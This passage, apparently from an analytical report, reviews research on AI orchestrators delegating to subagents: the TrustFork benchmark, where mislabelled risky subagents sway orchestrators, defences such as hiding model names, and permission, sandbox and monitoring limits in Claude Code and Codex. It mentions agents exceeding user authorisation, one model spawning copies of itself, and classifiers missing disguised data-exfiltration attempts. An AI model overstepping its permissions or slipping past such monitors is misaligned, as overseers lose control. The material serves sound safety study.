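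Mao and colleagues tested eight orchestrators, a stronger and a cheaper model from each of the GPT, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax families. All eight ran in the OpenCode harness, four also ran in OpenClaw, and four in Pi, for a total of 16 systems. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid, meaning the orchestrator had consulted the required number of subagents.

In one run, a user asked GLM-5.2, the orchestrator, to free disk space with an installed cache cleaner, whose script could delete every directory named "cache". GLM-5.2 had subagent A inspect the script and subagent B delete the files. Both subagents had false labels. Subagent A was from GLM-5.2's model family but was labelled as a model from another family, and the reverse was true of subagent B. A third subagent checked the result only after the files had been deleted.

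### What the false labels changed

The largest effect Mao and colleagues report comes from reversing the family labels. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true labels and 74.6% with reversed labels.

| What happened to the risky subagent | Label | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received work | Family | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Its response governed what was carried out | Family | 18.1% | 25.3% |
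| Received work | Model name | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Orchestrator adopted its response | Model name | 56.2% | 70.8% |
| Orchestrator consulted it first | Tier | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| Carried out an operation | Tier | 14.6% | 18.5% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the near-tripling. If the risky subagent received work in 62.3% of tasks with true family labels, it should have responded in far more than 25.9% of them, so the near-tripling probably applies to only some of the tasks. An increase of 4 to 15 percentage points is a safer estimate of the effect on who does the work and whose advice prevails.

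Even those increases may not be due to the labels alone, because the tasks with false labels also used a different mix of models as subagents. In one published comparison, the run with true labels had one subagent from the orchestrator's family and three from other families, while the run with false labels had four copies of one model. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to the label, but the change of models could explain part of it. Running each task twice with the same four models, changing only the labels, would isolate the labels' effect.

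Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) come closer to that experiment in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, though the sources they tested were news outlets, journals and shops instead of AI models. They gave 12 models pairs of articles with the same meaning but different sources, and several models consistently favoured particular sources. They also used real coverage of 3,855 news events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose.

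Some of these preferences were sensible. A model asked to recommend reading chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the paper was about health and 19% when it was about computer vision. Larger models generally had stronger preferences than smaller ones, so a more capable orchestrator won't necessarily pay less attention to names.

Family labels can affect a model's ratings even when they name no company. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story ingredients that contained no writing by any of the models. Calling a set "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by an average of 0.43 on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had chosen it. This may be related to GPT-5.5's preference for OpenAI's other model in DecisionBench. In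 TrustFork's mixed groups, the subagent that actually belonged to the orchestrator's family received about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than an even share.

Tests of newer models give more mixed results. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score four of his own texts, changing only the author named in the filename. On a ten-point scale, a label from the judge's own family rather than a rival's changed the average score by −0.10 for Sonnet, −0.04 for GPT and +0.05 for Gemini. But Sonnet scored one text 0.75 points higher with its own family's label and another 0.56 points lower, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct its bias.

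### When the orchestrator follows a contradicted response

TrustFork's best-known figure concerns cases in which another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky response. Mao and colleagues counted a failure if the orchestrator still adopted that response or let it govern what a subagent carried out:

failure rate = contradicted responses that the orchestrator still followed ÷ all contradicted responses.

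The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100.0% across the 16 systems, with an average of 72.0%. It excludes the many runs in which nothing contradicted the risky response, so it isn't the chance that an orchestrator follows bad advice. In OpenCode, for example, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, and 48.8% produced none even when it consulted all four.

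Mao and colleagues found that authority persisted after a contradiction in 760 runs, or 2.7% of the valid total. They don't report how many contradicted responses each system had. If the 760 runs are the failures behind the 72%, there were roughly 1,060 contradicted responses, or about 66 per system. A rate based on 66 cases has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The average also counts a system with very few contradictions as much as one with many.

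This explains how a system can cause little harm and still have a high failure rate. Suppose one system receives 10 contradicted responses in 1,000 runs and follows nine of them, while another receives 200 and follows 100. The first has a failure rate of 90% and the second 50%, but the second follows bad advice about 11 times as often. The harm score covers all valid runs and depends on the state of the files at the end. Following a risky response may also do little damage. In one run, a subagent checked an untrusted program by running it. The orchestrator preferred this to another subagent's safer check, but the program was harmless.

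Across all 16 systems, the correlation between harm score and failure rate is only about 0.14, so Mao and colleagues' conclusion that orchestrators followed contradicted responses most often in the systems with the least harm is not true of the benchmark as a whole. It is true of the two Kimi models in OpenCode, where they had the lowest harm scores, at 12.6 and 13.6 out of 100, and the highest failure rates, at 92.0% and 100.0%. In both OpenClaw and Pi, however, the system with the most harm also had the highest failure rate.

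In some OpenCode runs, the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one of them recommended something dangerous. A safer response was available in 84.0% of these tasks and decided the outcome in 25.0%. If both percentages refer to the same tasks, a safer response decided the outcome in about 30% of the tasks that had one. The orchestrator did not always adopt an unsafe claim in the remaining tasks, though. Orchestrators that had to consult all four subagents adopted unsafe claims in 33.5% of tasks with an unsafe response, compared with 63.8% when they could choose how many to consult.

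A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the runs. Mao and colleagues compared its judgements with those of human experts on 96 runs. The model and the experts agreed on 89 of them (92.7%) about whether the orchestrator had followed a contradicted risky response. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72. That is reasonable agreement, but the 760 recorded cases make up less than 3% of all the runs, so a few false alarms per hundred runs could account for many of them.

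The judge also saw the labels when it assessed who had authority, so they may have influenced its assessment too. It was instructed not to let a model's reputation replace evidence, but when Khan and colleagues gave a similar instruction to models choosing news articles, it did little to reduce the models' preferences.

### Three defences

Mao and colleagues tested three defences, with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator in all three harnesses. The first replaces each subagent's description with a letter and removes the names of models, companies, families and tiers from the reports. The second, attestation, keeps the names and verifies them. The third blocks every change to the files until the subagent has made a fresh read-only check.

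They scored each defence on eight measures of failure, including missed risks, poor checking and final harm, which gives 24 results across the three harnesses. The table shows harm on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Defence | Results improved, of 24 | Harm in OpenCode | Harm in OpenClaw | Harm in Pi | Seconds per task in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 | 153 |
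| Hide names | 20 | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 | 270 |
| Verify names | 11 | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 266 |
| Check before each change | 14 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 341 |

Hiding model names helped most consistently. The score for missed risks fell by 6.2 to 9.1 points, and orchestrators revised their judgements more readily after new evidence in all three harnesses. One likely reason is that this defence works both when the orchestrator assigns work and when it reads reports, and it needs no extra information from the subagents.

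How well the check before each change works depends more on the harness. It improved six of the eight measures in OpenCode and Pi but only two in OpenClaw, where a safer response reached the orchestrator in 20.0% of tasks, compared with 65.6% in OpenCode. The idea behind the check is still sound, because timing matters. When all four subagents reported and evidence contradicted one of them, risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards.

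Verifying names made final harm worse in every harness, though by only 0.2 points in OpenClaw. A verified name shows which model is answering but not what instructions it is following. In TrustFork, a correctly labelled subagent can have the risky goal, and verifying its name then makes it more believable. Verification still helps against a reseller that substitutes a weaker model.

Hiding model names did not reduce final harm overall, which averaged 18.3 across the three harnesses with names visible and 18.2 with them hidden. The benefit was in how the orchestrator reached its decisions. The defence results don't include how often the orchestrator followed contradicted responses, so they don't show whether hiding names would lower the 72% rate. The defence was also tested with only one orchestrator, which is limited evidence for recommending it to everyone.

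*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) provides separate evidence for hiding names. In its tests, copies of the same model answered a question, saw another copy's answer and then answered again. When labels showed which answer was the model's own and which was a peer's, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that disagreed with a peer on medical questions switched to the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Without the labels, it switched 51.2% of the time and kept its own answer 48.8% of the time.

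Removing the labels also made the switches more useful. The rate at which Qwen gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate at which it corrected its own wrong answer fell by only 14.9%. The peers were copies of the same model, so hiding their identity removed no useful information. It might do so when different models, such as Opus and Haiku, disagree.

A subagent's writing style can also reveal which model it is. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing two words in an answer made models significantly worse at recognising their own writing. Models therefore seem to rely on small habits of wording, which remain when software deletes only the model names. Having subagents report in a fixed format would leave less room for those habits.

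### Using names to choose and hiding them afterwards

A model-selection skill needs model names to look up scores and prices, but those names can mislead the orchestrator when it weighs the subagents' reports. One solution is to hide the names at that stage.

For the contracts job, the skill would pick two models to read the contract with the forged amendment. The harness would start them, keep a private record of which model wrote which report, and return the reports in random order as A and B. Report A might read "30 days, as amended", and report B "90 days, because the amendment is older than the contract". Without the models' names, the orchestrator would have to compare the dates in the two documents, which it should do even when it knows the names.

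This works less well when the orchestrator chooses the models itself. If it starts only one subagent, that choice reveals which model wrote the report. A separate session without the model names in its context could evaluate the report, though this would require another model call. Or a script could choose the model and show the orchestrator only that a reader is available. TrustFork tested neither arrangement. Neither is worth setting up for code that the orchestrator can run itself.

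Hiding model names also hides reputations that models deserve, such as Haiku's for missing forgeries. A record of results on similar work could replace the name, for example "this reader found 27 of 30 notice periods in a trial". Such a record would be more relevant than a brand and would apply only to the job tested.

A subagent's track record is probably more useful without the model's name beside it. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) showed eight models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, then asked them to bet on which would do better next time. In half the trials the expert had been right 90% of the time and the algorithm 50%, and in the other half these rates were swapped. The models bet on the algorithm more often overall, in 69.9% of trials on one task, although they had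 rated human experts as more trustworthy when asked directly. The main results date from mid-2024, but they show that a label can outweigh a visible record.

If the orchestrator has to see the subagents' model names, telling it what to look for in their reports seems more promising than telling it to ignore the names. Khan and colleagues found that instructing a model not to favour any news source had little effect. But when they asked a model choosing between Amazon sellers to put price first, it picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time instead of 48.4%. A developer could likewise instruct the orchestrator to prefer the report that quotes a signed clause with a consistent date.

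Model names should not determine permissions either. A user can give the contract readers read-only access to files, whichever models they are. The harness should still log the real names, because whoever maintains the model-selection skill needs to know which model accepted the forgery.

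## Delegation without human review

When an orchestrator delegates part of a job, a person could check the model it chose, the brief it wrote, the subagent's permissions, the company that will receive the data, and the result. The job with 40 supplier contracts shows that only some of these checks are still useful after the work is done.

| What a person could check | In the contracts job | Can the user put a mistake right afterwards? |
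|---|---|---|
| Model | Haiku reads the contracts | Yes, by running the job again on a stronger model |
| Brief | "Report the notice period in each contract" | Yes, by rewriting the brief and running the job again |
| Permissions | The subagent can read the folder but not change it | Not always, since a subagent with wider permissions could delete a file |
| Company that receives the data | Anthropic | No, because the company already has the contracts |
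| Result | A list of 40 notice periods | Yes, until somebody relies on it |

The permissions and the company have to be checked before the agent delegates, but checks on the model, the brief or the result can wait, provided that the user can still find out what happened.

### Where the data goes

An orchestrator that ranks models by score and price alone can send private code to a company the user never approved, because leaderboards don't list the companies a user has agreed to share files with.

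Suppose a programmer's employer has approved only Anthropic, but the programmer's computer also has an OpenRouter key for a hobby project. The orchestrator starts a subagent to look for a bug and, as its skill recommends, chooses the cheapest model that scores at least 50, which was DeepSeek V4 Pro in ariobarin's example. The subagent sends its brief and the source files it has read to OpenRouter, which passes them to a company that runs the model. Two companies that the employer has never dealt with now have its code, even though the orchestrator followed the skill correctly. A ranking by score and price would not prevent this.

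Claude Code's ordinary subagents can't make this mistake, because the four names the orchestrator can use all refer to Anthropic's models. But an agent that can run shell commands can also call another company's service if it has a key. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, lets Claude use Google's Gemini service on his own computer to generate images, as he explains in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Shihipar chose Google himself, but the same key would normally work for text too, so an agent could use it to send Google something he had not meant to share.

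Claude Code's auto mode gives some protection by using a second model, the classifier, to check risky actions before they run. The classifier can block these actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its rules forbid sending data to a service the user never specified, and only the repository the agent is working in is trusted by default. An early version let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, many of them disguised.

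A skill can avoid most of the problem by removing unapproved companies' models before ranking the rest. The approval should cover the company that runs the model, which may not be its developer. DeepSeek V4 Pro has downloadable weights, so an approved cloud company could host it without the developer receiving the code. A reseller of Claude should be approved even if the employer has already approved Anthropic, because the reseller also has access to the data.

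### The case for asking first

The argument for having a person approve each delegation has four premises:

1. The choice of subagent settles who reads the evidence and who acts on it.
2. Models sometimes choose badly.
3. The user sees only a summary and can't easily notice a bad choice afterwards.
4. A person asked beforehand would catch enough bad choices to justify the delay.

There is good evidence for the first premise. In Wang and Mannby's forgery tests, Opus usually made far more mistakes when Haiku read the files for it than when it read them itself. One choice of model can also affect more than one subagent. According to Anthropic, if a Claude Code session on Opus starts a reviewer on Haiku, the reviewer's own subagents run on Haiku by default. The premise is weaker when work is divided as in Delegent, where the main model does the difficult step itself.

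The second premise is also true, though bad choices often do little harm. The orchestrators in DecisionBench usually failed to pick the best-suited peer, and their final scores barely changed. In TrustFork, risky subagents received more work when the labels were false, although the mix of models also differed. Less is known about the briefs. When Willison asked whether Fable and Opus understand Haiku's limits well enough to give it more detailed instructions, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team said they had no hard data.

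Users' ability to spot a bad choice afterwards depends on the product and the work. Claude Code normally runs subagents in the background. When one finishes successfully, the user can open its transcript from the task list for 30 seconds before it disappears from the list. If that subagent started others, the user gets only the first subagent's summary. A user who was away when the work finished may therefore see an answer with no sign of which models produced it.

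*Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a version of Codex released on 14 July encrypted the briefs that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra send to their subagents. The session history on the user's computer still showed that the agent had delegated a task and what the subagent returned, but only OpenAI's servers could decrypt the brief. Briefs from the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna stayed readable. OpenAI gave no official explanation, and users guessed that it wanted to stop competitors from training on the instructions. A request opened in June for a separate readable copy was still open when Vaughan wrote. Later versions may behave differently, so a team that needs to read the briefs can check a session file from the version it uses.

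The third premise is much stronger for the contracts job than for programming, where the user can run the tests.

### How often people catch a bad request

The last premise is the weakest. The closest measurements come from permission prompts, which ask a programmer to approve an agent's command before it runs. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

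A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. An experiment in the same post is more informative. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

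The testers would have added very little to the automated check. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped six of those. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An orchestrator that started hundreds of subagents and asked its user about each one would soon reach 50 prompts.

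Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, which it did for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a real database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It reported in its earlier post that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

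Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

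A bad choice of model is probably harder to catch than a dangerous command. Anyone can see the danger in a command that deletes a database, but "Run Haiku on the contracts folder?" looks harmless even if the folder contains a forgery. Auto mode wouldn't help much either. It checks a delegation before the subagent starts, but its published rules concern destruction, leaks, weakened security and skipped safeguards, and don't cover whether a model reads well enough for the job.

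Whether asking is worth the trouble also depends on what a bad choice costs. Suppose a share *b* of delegations are bad, a reviewer catches a share *c* of the bad ones, each bad one costs *L*, and each review costs *R*. Asking pays when

*bcL* > *R*.

Suppose 5% of delegations are bad and a 15-second review costs 25 cents of somebody's time. If reviewers catch 17% of the bad ones, review saves money only when a bad delegation costs more than about $29. If they catch 5%, the threshold is $100. Fixing a poor choice of model for a routine search may cost a dollar, so reviewing that choice loses money. Sending private code to the wrong company could easily cost more than $100, so even an inattentive reviewer might be worth having. But a fixed list of approved companies would prevent that mistake without human review.

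Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted something else, so the 39% isn't a rate of mistakes caught. Still, the difference shows that users don't approve plans as routinely as permission requests. An orchestrator could ask for approval once, before it starts, by showing on one screen which jobs it will delegate, to which models, run by which companies, and with what access. No study has shown that people would catch more bad choices this way, but they would be interrupted once instead of 20 times.

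Some people already choose when to review an agent's actions. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer called Kai uses auto mode for all his own coding, often with three or four sessions at once. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's work for him, he switches back to checking each action himself.

### Leaving the choice to the model

Members of the Claude Code team argue that strong models do better when people leave more to the models' judgement. Wu and Shihipar told Willison that the team had cut Claude Code's standing instructions by 80% for the newest models. They removed examples because Claude was more creative without them, and they also removed many prohibitions. Wu explained that an instruction that is right 90% of the time misleads the model the other 10%. For example, an instruction to verify every change to a web page is wrong when the user wants a quick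 fix to one line of text. Willison followed similar advice in July when he told Claude to use its own judgement about cheaper models.

OpenAI similarly reports, in a passage that Willison quotes, that shorter standing instructions improved scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests and cut costs by 33–67%.

This is reasonable evidence for giving strong models fewer instructions about how to work, but much weaker evidence that they choose other models well. In AOrchestra, a random mix of two single-model setups did at least as well as the orchestrator's own choices. Shihipar also thinks the choice is hard, because a larger model sometimes needs fewer tokens than a smaller one on a difficult problem. He says that for some work "you really just want frontier intelligence almost all the time".

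Wu says that the team is moving towards a world in which people don't need to be in the loop, but a named owner still reviews every change to the most critical parts of Claude Code. Automated review took over the outer parts over more than six months. People reviewed everything at first, and stopped only for files where the automated reviewer was catching every problem. When a change caused an incident, the team added it to the automated reviewer's tests. Auto mode also has fixed prohibitions, such as one on sending secrets outside the organisation, which the classifier should never override.

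A team could introduce automatic delegation in the same way. It could have a reviewer check every choice of model for a month and record any changes, then stop reviewing the kinds of job where the reviewer changed nothing.

In *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say*, Markus Eisele (2026), a Java developer and writer, takes a middle position. He is happy to let software make routine model choices, because a cheaper model leaves more of his budget for difficult work. But he wants to see each choice and be able to change it, especially when an investigation gets stuck. He would judge the arrangement by what it costs to get a code change he can accept, since repeated explanations and corrections can use up the saving.

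His example is an invented online shop that creates duplicate orders after a request times out. A cheap model may be able to find the setting that controls retries. Working out what happened after the other system had already saved the order takes more investigation, and a stronger model might be worth its price for that if it also gets the right code and tools. The difficulty becomes clear only during the work, so a user who approved a model at the start would have done so before knowing how hard the task was.

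Eisele's position fits the evidence on permission prompts fairly well, because a user intervenes only when something seems wrong. But it relies on the user noticing, and a confident wrong answer about a notice period is harder to notice than a stuck investigation. Users can also overrule a good choice for bad reasons. Eisele admits in *What It Takes To Trust Automatic Model Routing* (2026) that he wants to try every new coding model when it comes out.

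Eisele also needs better records than the products keep by default. At IBM, he is running experiments that record what an assistant read, which claims it checked, and where an assumption entered the conversation. With that history, a user could decide whether to supply more information, ask for a stronger model, or accept the result. The history would be incomplete if the briefs were encrypted.

### Limits set in advance

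A user can set a limit once, in advance, and it will apply to every delegation. Each kind of limit prevents only certain failures.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed models and companies | Ordinary subagents sending data to an unapproved company | A poor choice from the list, or data sent by a shell command |
| One forced model | Unexpected choices, good or bad | A model that is too weak for hard jobs or too expensive for easy ones |
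| Read-only access | A misled subagent changing or deleting files | A false report |
| Caps on depth and number | Long chains of subagents and sudden bursts of them | Many subagents one after another |
| Token budget | Unlimited spending | Bad work within the budget, and work cut off halfway |
| Log of models and briefs | Nothing beforehand, though it shows what went wrong | Any harm already done |

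The table has no row for the forged amendment. Haiku could be on the approved list, have read-only access and stay within its budget, and still report the wrong notice period. Preventing that error requires a more capable model or a check of the source.

#### Claude Code

Claude Code delegates a task to a subagent without asking the user when the task matches the subagent's description. Users can forbid particular subagents, or all delegation, in the settings. Anthropic documented the following limits in late November 2026.

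Besides an organisation's list of permitted models, a switch can force every subagent to use one model. The switch also applies to agents in larger automated workflows, but not to a fork, which is a copy of the main conversation that continues separately and keeps that conversation's model.

Subagents inherit the main conversation's permissions. If the main session runs in auto mode, accepts all file edits or skips permission prompts, its subagents do the same, and Claude Code ignores any other permission mode in their settings files, even a stricter one. Limiting a subagent's tools is more reliable. For example, a subagent that reads contracts can't change files in any mode if it only has tools for reading and searching them. Its list of tools should leave out the shell, which can also write files, although Anthropic's example of a restricted researcher includes it.

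When a background subagent needs permission for something, the request appears in the main session with the subagent's name. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, it applies to everything in it, including the main conversation and every other subagent, even if the user meant it only for one cheap file-reading subagent.

By default, subagents can start others up to three layers below the main conversation, and Claude can't start more while 20 are running. There is no limit on the total number a session can start, so if each subagent took six minutes and was then replaced, a session could run 200 in an hour. A user can limit how many turns a subagent takes. If it reaches that limit, Claude receives its unfinished output, marked as partial.

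Claude Code scans each subagent's final report before the orchestrator reads it. It marks text that imitates the harness's own messages or mentions permission settings, and adds a header warning that any claim of approval in the report does not carry the user's authority. In auto mode, the classifier also reviews what the subagent did. Anthropic explained earlier in the year that this review only adds a warning, while the check before delegation can block the delegation. The check before delegation exists because a subagent receives the orchestrator's brief as if a user had written it, so everything in it looks authorised. None of these checks tests whether the report is true.

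To keep a lasting record, a user can have Claude Code run a script that logs whenever a subagent starts or stops. If a subagent had to switch to a backup model, its report begins with a line naming that model, and the log should include that line.

#### Codex

In mid-June 2026, OpenAI stated that Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, a version released on 22 June added a choice of three modes: no delegation, delegation only on explicit request, and delegation whenever Codex judges it useful. In the explicit-request mode, a project's instruction file could not trigger delegation without a request from the user.

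By 3 September, OpenAI's documentation had a looser rule. Codex on a user's own computer delegates when the user asks, or when a project's instruction file or a skill calls for it. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's hosted agent, the highest setting, Ultra, may also delegate without being asked if parallel work would clearly improve speed or quality. A skill downloaded from a stranger can therefore make Codex start subagents the user never asked for. Someone who installs a model-selection skill should check it for instructions to delegate as well as reading its rankings.

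Codex subagents inherit the main session's sandbox, which restricts what they can reach. A settings file can make a subagent read-only, but permission changes the user made during the session override it. If the user has switched off approvals, a reviewer configured as read-only may run without them too. When nobody is there to answer a new approval request, the action fails and the orchestrator receives the error.

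The caps also changed. In June, Codex allowed six open threads and one layer of subagents by default. The September documentation describes a setting that caps the number of threads but gives no default, and it lists no setting for depth. It also describes a switch that turns subagents off completely.

Vaughan also describes a token budget for a group of subagents. Codex warns when the budget runs low and stops the current turn when it runs out. Such a budget could have stopped the session in which Sol started seven more copies of itself. However, OpenAI's September list of subagent settings includes neither this budget nor the three delegation modes, so users should test both before relying on them.

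Budgets also need to be larger than one might expect. Cached input counts towards Vaughan's sample budget of 100,000 tokens, so a single subagent that adds 2,000 tokens to its conversation at each step, and rereads the rest, would exceed the budget on its tenth step.

Organisations can restrict the available models in Codex too. In a guide updated on 25 November, Crosley writes that the GPT-6.2 models stay off in business and education workspaces until an administrator enables them. This prevents an orchestrator from moving work to a new model before anyone has tested it.

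### Who answers for the choice

Someone has to set the limits and answer for them. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) explains why this matters more when the delegate is software. A scientist running an experiment is careful from the start because they know a bad decision could affect their own future. When an AI system makes the same decision, the consequences fall on the people around it. If Haiku misreads a contract, the company misses a deadline and an employee has to explain why. The people who decided what Haiku could read and who would check its work therefore have to take that care themselves.

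In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a fuller system. They argue that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as work, and that current systems handle the transfer with rules of thumb.

Their main proposal on authority is that an agent delegating part of a task should pass on only the access that part requires, such as permission to read certain rows of a database. For high-stakes work, the access should last only as long as the task and may need a person's approval. A separate permission would determine what access an agent may grant to others, because an agent can be good at its own job but poor at judging which other agents to trust. If a subagent started behaving suspiciously, the system would cancel its access and that of every agent below it.

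Subagents in Claude Code and Codex mostly inherit the main session's permissions by default, though a user can narrow those permissions by hand.

To keep delegation accountable, Tomašev and colleagues want agents to delegate only work that somebody can verify. If a task is too vague or too expensive to check, the agent should divide it until each part can be checked. For example, "Read the contracts" would become 40 requests, each for a clause, a document name and a date. In a longer chain, each agent would monitor the one directly below it and send a signed report to the one above. The agent at the top would judge how well its own delegate monitors others, instead of inspecting every layer.

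A signature shows who made a report and that nobody has altered it, but not that the report is right. A subagent misled by a forged contract would still sign its false report. The proposal includes no experiments, and much of it concerns large markets in which agents from different companies bid for work, but its treatment of human review is more immediately useful. Tomašev and colleagues would base the response to a failure mainly on whether anyone can undo it. A system can retry a failed search, but it should stop or call a person when something important and irreversible goes wrong. They also note that people following long chains of an agent's reasoning become unreliable at finding errors, which fits Anthropic's results.

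*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes how software could record such a grant. A person signs a digital credential that names the agent, its permissions, and when they start and end. The credential expires automatically, and the owner can revoke it sooner. A separate ownership record identifies the person responsible for the agent, even when the agent has no current permissions. A subagent that reads contracts might have a credential that lasts an hour, after which it would lose access to the folder even if it had been forgotten.

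Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not require a person to approve every action. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, so approving everything by habit is a poor way to meet the requirement. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

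Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and it does not apply yet because an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, access to education and critical infrastructure. The law firm VdA gives the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, as 2 August 2028.

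An agent that fixes a company's code or lists its notice periods would not normally count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants probably would. If that agent had cheap subagents read the applications, the person overseeing it would need to know how well the subagents' models did this. That would be difficult if the agent picked a different model each week based on the latest scores and prices.
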